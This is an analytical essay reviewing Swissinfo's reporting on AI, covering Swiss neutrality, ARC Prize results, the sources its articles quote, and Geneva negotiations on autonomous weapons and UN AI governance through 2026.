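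### Neutrality as an asset and a problem

In answer to Parmelin's question, Chakravorti also said he thought Washington had favoured countries aligned with its interests, and that Switzerland, neutral and outside NATO, looked as if it could be equally friendly to China. The list of exempt countries only partly supports this. It includes Ireland, which is also neutral and outside NATO, and omits NATO members such as Poland and Portugal, so neutrality may have counted against Switzerland but can't have been the only criterion.

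In the same interview, he saw neutrality as an advantage for diplomacy. He said Switzerland could host a centre for trust in digital technology, though Singapore and the United Arab Emirates might want that role too.

Swissinfo's *Why China's approach to AI intrigues Switzerland*, also from early 2025, explores this idea of Switzerland as a mediator. It explains that China was early to regulate recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and requires AI-generated content to reflect the "core values of socialism". The Swiss foreign ministry called dialogue with China on AI "extremely important", and Swiss diplomats had already held talks in Beijing.

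The article quotes nine experts, who disagree sharply. Elisabeth L'Orange of the consultancy Deloitte described Chinese data protection as "the Wild West". Guangyu Qiao-Franco of Radboud University in the Netherlands found the image of China as a country without ethics frustrating and called its system "a democracy that differs from Western models". Elsewhere the article calls the same system authoritarian, but it does not address the contradiction.

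The experts also disagreed about Switzerland's suitability. Daniele Gerundino, formerly of the International Organisation for Standardisation, thought the country could combine the best of the American and Chinese approaches. Rongsheng Zhu of Tsinghua University in Beijing said that Swiss sanctions against Russia had destroyed the country's credibility as a mediator. Tobias Pulver of ETH Zurich pointed to Switzerland's dependence on American chips and Chinese trade, and predicted that "sooner or later, it will have to pick a side".

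Switzerland could address Zhu's objection by changing its sanctions policy, but Pulver's would remain even if the country never imposed another sanction.

By 2026, Swissinfo was reporting more on the drawbacks of neutrality. Zhang (2026), in *In AI arms race, Swiss neutrality is double-edged sword*, described Switzerland's rise as an AI hub. The introduction to the article's Arabic version names Google and Anthropic among the companies interested in the country, and mentions fears that military neutrality could limit access to lucrative defence markets abroad. On 16 September, Ibrahim (2026), in *Caught between the US and China, can Switzerland stay neutral*, asked whether Switzerland could still be neutral when it depends on both the US and China for its technology. Pulver had made a similar point a year and a half earlier.

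The occasion was a 27 September vote on writing stricter neutrality into the constitution. The proposal would have barred sanctions against warring states unless the UN had adopted them, according to the foreign ministry (FDFA). Voters rejected it, so the kind of sanctions Zhu objected to can continue. The result did not reduce dependence on foreign technology.

Swissinfo has found at least one case in which a Swiss address had practical value. RISC-V International, which maintains an open standard for designing processors, moved from Delaware to Zurich in 2020 to avoid political interference. Its chief executive, Andrea Gallo, told Swissinfo that being in Switzerland was "testament to our neutrality", but he also said the association complies with every country's trade rules. Neutrality is much easier for RISC-V International because it publishes a standard and does not sell chips.

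### Human-level AI

In autumn 2025, Swissinfo's *Switzerland aspires to build ‘human’ artificial intelligence* examined whether Swiss developers were close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as human-level understanding and adaptability. It reported that Giotto.ai, a Swiss start-up, was leading the ARC Prize, a contest based on visual puzzles. In each puzzle, a program is given a few pairs of coloured grids. It has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply that rule to a new grid. Giotto.ai reported solving 27.08% of the puzzles, more than GPT-5 or Grok 4.

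Swissinfo also mentioned that Lab42, an institute in Davos, had reported a score of 34% for one of its teams in 2024. The article does not explain that this score came from an earlier and easier set of puzzles, so readers could easily have concluded that the Davos team was ahead.

The contest closed on 3 November 2025. NVARC, a team from the American chipmaker Nvidia, won with about 24%, and Giotto.ai was not among the prize winners. The winning score was lower than Giotto.ai's earlier score because the organisers used a separate, hidden set of puzzles for the final ranking. Contest programs had to run offline on modest hardware, while commercial models do not have this limit. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored more than 80% on the same generation of puzzles.

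Giotto.ai aimed to come close to general intelligence within a year, and its chief executive, Aldo Podestà, told Swissinfo that any application would be possible if it did. A year later, Swissinfo reported that the company was launching a "sovereign" AI operating system for the general public and that large companies such as the insurer Groupe Mutuel already used its tool.

To its credit, the feature quotes people who doubted the company. Torsten Hoefler, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, said that language models give an illusion of intelligence through "statistical imitation, not true understanding". He was more hopeful about reasoning models, which break a problem into steps, and described his own group's results with them as "almost human-like". Marco Zaffalon, scientific director of the AI institute IDSIA in Lugano, was more dismissive. He thought current models recognise patterns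 but do not understand causes, so they cannot really reason about what would have happened if something had been different. He also thought they could not reach AGI without a new approach, and that the promises of OpenAI and Anthropic were little more than hype to attract capital.

Later results have undermined Zaffalon's charge of hype. When he made it, GPT-5 and Grok 4 still scored below Giotto.ai's 27% on the ARC puzzles, but within months a commercial model had passed 80%. That model came from Google, which was not one of the two companies he named, but it was a language model of the kind he was dismissing.

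The jump in scores doesn't settle Zaffalon's narrower claim, because solving grid puzzles is different from understanding causes in the physical world. But his claim is hard to test as he put it. He allowed that models may seem to reason about alternatives and said this came from imitating human text, so no answer from a model could count against it. Hoefler's remark that people do much more than solve puzzles has held up better, since a high ARC score alone shows only skill at ARC.

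Peter Kirchschläger, an ethicist at the University of Lucerne, feared that machines would replace people in making decisions "without anyone being accountable", and wanted them only to carry out what humans had decided. His concern matters more as AI systems improve. But his rule is difficult to apply to an AI agent that makes hundreds of small choices while carrying out one instruction, and the article does not address how to distinguish deciding from executing.

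### Who is quoted, and who is missing

The interviewees are mostly professors and heads of institutes, many from ETH Zurich and EPFL. Salathé appears in both the chip article and the sovereignty feature. The China article has the widest range of interviewees, including a researcher in Beijing who criticises Switzerland directly. The chip article quotes Swiss officials, researchers and business representatives, but no American official or export control specialist who could have explained the rule.

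The clearest gap is that the AGI feature quotes nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It includes Zaffalon's accusation against two of them without a reply, although Swissinfo had reported months earlier that both had opened offices in Zurich.

Swissinfo also appears to report little on AI safety research, meaning research on keeping very capable systems under human control. None of the AI headlines on its science pages in autumn 2026 was about safety or alignment research, though it may have published older or smaller items. Swiss researchers do relevant work. For example, Florian Tramèr's group at ETH Zurich studies how AI systems fail under attack.

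The subject does come up in passing. Chakravorti told Ibrahim that AI models could take malicious actions "completely beyond our control", and the interview then moved on to China's efficiency. The RTS article that Swissinfo republished cites a Politico survey in which two in three Americans saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity, and presents the openness of Apertus as reassuring. Openness helps outsiders study a model, but it doesn't give anyone a way to control a dangerous one, and developers cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

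## Reporting from Geneva on autonomous weapons and AI governance

Swissinfo pays more attention to the control of AI in its coverage of "International Geneva", its name for the UN bodies, diplomatic missions and humanitarian organisations in the city. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners call them killer robots, a term Swissinfo often uses in headlines.

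### How one country can block a treaty

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty from 1980 with 128 parties. Most of its restrictions are in separate protocols on landmines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and a few other weapons. Each country can choose which protocols to accept but must accept at least two. Rules on autonomous weapons would most likely become a new protocol.

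The parties would first have to agree on a mandate, which sets out what diplomats may work on and for how long, and later on the text. They make all such decisions by consensus, so a single objection blocks a proposal. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, reported in September 2026 that 70 parties supported negotiations. That is 55% of the CCW's 128 parties, which would win a majority vote but does not meet the consensus rule.

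Countries that could decline to join a protocol may still block it, because a widely accepted ban also puts pressure on countries outside it. Allies may refuse to operate alongside banned weapons, and banks may stop financing their makers. An advantage of the consensus rule is that the big military powers have at least tolerated any agreement reached. The drawback is that any deal is likely to reflect "a low common denominator", according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

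### A campaigner's anger

Simon Bradley's Swissinfo article *Killer robots* covers a week of CCW talks, probably in March 2019. It opens with Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch "fuming" about the result. Wareham also coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, then a coalition of 100 non-governmental organisations. She complained that governments were only discussing non-binding principles and expected this to continue for "another year or two", but it went on for longer.

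The headline is a question about whether countries will "do something" or "do nothing", the two groups Wareham divided them into. The Swiss government didn't fit either group. It had rejected calls for a ban in 2017 but was open to regulation if necessary. Its disarmament ambassador, Sabrina Dallafior, told the newspaper *Le Temps* that nobody knew exactly what to prohibit, and that a ban might include systems that help prevent collateral damage. Bradley put the Swiss position at the end, so the article is more balanced than its opening suggests.

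Bradley also reported the case against a treaty. Supporters said autonomous weapons would choose targets more accurately than soldiers, would not act out of fear or vengeance, and would kill fewer civilians. He named the US, Russia, Israel and South Korea as opponents of a treaty, but only summarized the argument and did not attribute it to any person or government. The campaigners' case, by contrast, came from a named person who was angry.

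The article is also unclear about whether such weapons existed. Bradley wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not exist, but a photo caption describes Israel's Harpy as an autonomous weapon that waits until it detects an enemy radar and then destroys it. Both statements can be true if "fully autonomous" requires more than attacking a target unaided, but the article doesn't define the term.

### The *Inside Geneva* podcast

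Imogen Foulkes hosts Swissinfo's *Inside Geneva Podcast*, whose stated purpose is to put big questions "to those working to tackle them" in the city. The page for her episode *Killer robots*, from around September 2021, lists four guests, none of whom represents a government: Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Wareham, the law professor Paola Gaeta and Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation Pax.

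The guests made different points in Foulkes's accompanying column, *Should robots fight our wars?*. Davison said the ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to keep the rest under "meaningful human control". Gaeta asked what that phrase means, and who is responsible if someone uses a weapon without such control. Wareham spoke of an "accountability gap", because a court cannot prosecute a robot and it is unclear whether the commander who activated it would be guilty. War crimes generally require intent, and a commander whose weapon unexpectedly attacks a hospital may not have intended the attack.

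The column has some factual problems. Foulkes used American drone strikes in Pakistan and Afghanistan as examples of semi-autonomous weapons, and wrote that the drones "are programmed, and off they go". Crews on the ground flew those drones by remote control, and a person decided when to fire. Her description blurs the distinction between remotely controlled and autonomous weapons, which a treaty would have to make. Foulkes also cited Washington's statement that a strike had prevented an attack in Kabul. She may have meant the strike of 29 August 2021, which the Pentagon admitted within weeks had killed ten civilians, seven of them children. She did attribute the statement and warn that drones had killed civilians before.

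The two pages also quote Slijper differently. In the column, he says it will be too late if there is no treaty "within ten years", but on the podcast page he says "within two years". The rest of the quotation is the same. His deadline is either 2031 or 2023, depending on the version, so it is worth checking the recording before citing him.

The column is most useful on the alternatives to the CCW. Foulkes explained that CCW talks on landmines and cluster munitions had failed, and that like-minded countries then agreed the Ottawa and Oslo conventions among themselves. This is slightly simplified, because the CCW did adopt stricter rules on mines in 1996, though campaigners found them too weak. The US, Russia and China have joined neither convention. If campaigners took the same route with autonomous weapons, they could get a clear ban, but probably without the countries furthest ahead in building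 them.

In December 2021 the CCW's review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate. By then the Swiss position had shifted from two years earlier, when Dallafior worried about prohibiting too much too soon. Her successor, Felix Baumann, warned that technology "risks overtaking our deliberations", according to the Reuters report in Cyprus Mail's *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021).

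### Two accounts of the experts' report

The next review conference was due in November 2026. To prepare for it, a Group of Governmental Experts, made up of diplomats and specialists from the member states, spent three years working on possible elements of an agreement. The group finished in the early hours of 5 September.

Four days later, Dorian Burkhalter wrote in Swissinfo's geopolitics newsletter that the member states had "managed to agree on a definition of these weapons" and on some basic principles (*Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*, 2026). Human Rights Watch saw progress in the resulting report because it affirmed that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But the organization also called the report "significantly watered down" and listed the substantial cuts that Russia, the US and others had secured.

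The final text no longer refers to the design and development of the weapons, so rules based on it might restrict how an army uses a weapon without affecting the company that builds it. The text covers only international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, whereas earlier versions covered all international law. It therefore excludes human rights law, which would matter if police used such weapons. It also drops references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do can hardly judge beforehand whether an attack is lawful, and investigators need traceability to find out what went wrong.

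Burkhalter mentioned none of these cuts. He also left out the level of support, which Human Rights Watch put at a record 76 states, including the 70 CCW parties. The most important omission, even for a short newsletter, was the consensus rule, which largely determined whether countries would open negotiations in November. He called that question open without explaining that a single objection could prevent negotiations.

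Burkhalter was more careful than most about whether anyone had already used autonomous weapons. He reported that the UN and the ICRC could not confirm it, and that stories about Ukrainian drones with AI did not rule out human control. By contrast, Human Rights Watch wrote of "growing reports" of their deployment, and campaigners told the Associated Press in November that they had been deployed in a few instances. Burkhalter overstated the case only when he called it "certain" that they would eventually be deployed.

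### The November conference

Before the review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties start negotiating rules. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, according to *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report published by Chronicle.lu. That is more than the 76 counted in September, though the two counts may have used different criteria.

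Foulkes described the week in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The US then proposed spending five years discussing optional guidelines. At about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, the diplomats emerged with a compromise to spend two more years developing an international instrument, which might or might not be legally binding.

The compromise depended on the choice of verb. Some countries had objected to "negotiate", and the parties settled on "elaborate", the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told AFP (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). This wording lets supporters of a treaty say that work on one has begun without committing opponents to one. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a "significant step forward" in a statement quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous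 weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Neither the ministry, whose ambassador had brokered the deal, nor the campaigners who called it a "nothing burger" were neutral.

Swissinfo's report of the outcome was much less distinctive than its earlier coverage. Ziegler, a law professor in Lausanne, reproduced its opening on his blog. Those sentences match a German text that Südostschweiz's *Regeln für Killerroboter* credits to the Swiss news agency. Knauth (2026), in *Folgenreiche KI-Entwicklung*, published almost the same text seven minutes earlier and credited the German agency dpa. Swissinfo's report is therefore almost certainly translated agency copy, and was probably first written in a German newsroom, even though the conference took place in Geneva and Swissinfo has journalists who know the subject well.

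The agency text is accurate and explains the next step more clearly than some of the other reports. Experts will discuss further elements until 2028 and recommend whether they should lead to a binding treaty. The reports differ more in whom they blame and quote.

| Report of the outcome | Opponents named | People and groups quoted |
|---|---|---|
| German-language agency text (Südostschweiz) | US | Stop Killer Robots |
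| Foulkes for NPR | US, Russia, Israel | ICRC, Future of Life Institute, unnamed delegate and campaigners |
| AFP (The New Indian Express) | US, Russia | Thöni, Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch |
| Reuters (Chronicle.lu) | US, Russia, Israel | Thöni, Stop Killer Robots, unnamed diplomat |
| Associated Press (ABC News) | Russia, US | UN disarmament chief, Brazil's ambassador, campaigners |

The agency text doesn't mention Russia, a serious gap that would leave readers thinking the obstruction came mostly from the US. Reuters wrote that Russian opposition had weakened the outcome, and advocacy groups told the Associated Press that Russia was the main obstructer.

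Of the five reports, Foulkes's has the most detail about the negotiations, but it only loosely connects the problem to the proposed solution. To explain the urgency, she pointed to civilian deaths from semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, and cited a UN figure that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. She also wrote that humans still control these drones. A treaty on autonomous weapons might stop things from getting worse, but it would leave most of today's drones legal.

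### The case against a treaty

Neither the five reports nor Swissinfo's earlier pieces quote an official from a country that opposed binding rules. The coverage relies mostly on campaigners and the ICRC, and much less on Swiss diplomats. The ICRC appears especially often. On 3 August 2026 Foulkes profiled Philippe Stoll, its "techplomat", in *Inside Geneva’s Summer Profiles*, and the next day her *How do the Geneva conventions work in a cyber war?* covered its plan for a digital emblem to protect it from hackers. The ICRC has authority as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, but it is also an advocate on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots are not independent of each other, since Wareham worked for both.

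Swissinfo gives the opponents' reasons briefly and second-hand. Bradley's article includes their claims about accuracy and civilian deaths, and Foulkes wrote in 2021 that the US, China, Russia and Israel feared restrictions before the technology was ready for wide use. According to the Associated Press, Russia and the US want fewer limits on developing such weapons. The US also made its case publicly in a 2018 paper for the CCW on the humanitarian benefits of these technologies, so a journalist could have quoted it without an interview.

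The accuracy argument deserves more attention than it gets. If a machine distinguishes soldiers from civilians more reliably than a frightened 20-year-old does, a ban could lead to more deaths. But this is a weaker argument against regulation than against a complete ban. Thöni said the work ahead is to sort out which weapons the law can forbid and which it can only regulate. A treaty that made this distinction could permit accurate systems. It would also give governments a reason to prove that their systems are accurate, which so far they have mostly just asserted.

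The main conflict is over weapons that target people. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions was "not something that you can fix with better technology". On this view, such weapons would be wrong even if they killed fewer civilians. Someone who cares mainly about the number of deaths would disagree, and testing the weapons' accuracy cannot settle that disagreement. The experts' report does not address it, because the states that weakened the text also removed the reference to ethical considerations.

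Hinds also said that the commander remains accountable under existing law, whereas Wareham had warned of an accountability gap. Hinds's view would mean that the main problem is enforcing existing rules, which is close to what opponents of a new treaty say, while Wareham's would mean that the law itself needs to change. Both women want a treaty, which may be why their disagreement gets little attention.

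### The July meetings on AI governance

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN General Assembly created it so that governments, companies and researchers could share experience and develop common approaches to non-military AI. It is much easier to run than the CCW because it cannot adopt binding rules, so a country risks almost nothing by attending.

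The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies and one of the organisers, emphasised that every government had an equal seat. That is a real change for countries with no say in US, Chinese or EU rules, but an equal seat matters less when there is nothing to vote on. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), the preparations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups put safety first. ITU also reported a consensus that the process should continue, but based this on just over 500 submissions, about a third of the total, that had asked for it.

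The Dialogue also received a preliminary report from a new 40-member scientific panel co-chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

AI for Good, ITU's annual summit, followed in the same week. It is mainly a conference and exhibition, with no regulatory power. Its influence comes through technical standards, which are voluntary unless governments write them into law. In 2026 ITU announced a group to work on digital identity for AI agents and on keeping their behaviour trustworthy, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). A new commission also met there, co-chaired by Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and by Marc Benioff, whose company Salesforce sells AI agents. ITU counted more than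 12,000 participants from 177 countries across the summit and a second conference, the WSIS Forum. These are the organiser's descriptions of its own events, and they contain no criticism.

Swissinfo's *Geneva G7 counter-summit debates perils of AI* (2026), published on 15 June in its "Swiss AI" section, covers a meeting in Geneva where opponents of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, discussed AI and inequality. The headline emphasizes the dangers of AI, as do the outlet's headlines about killer robots.
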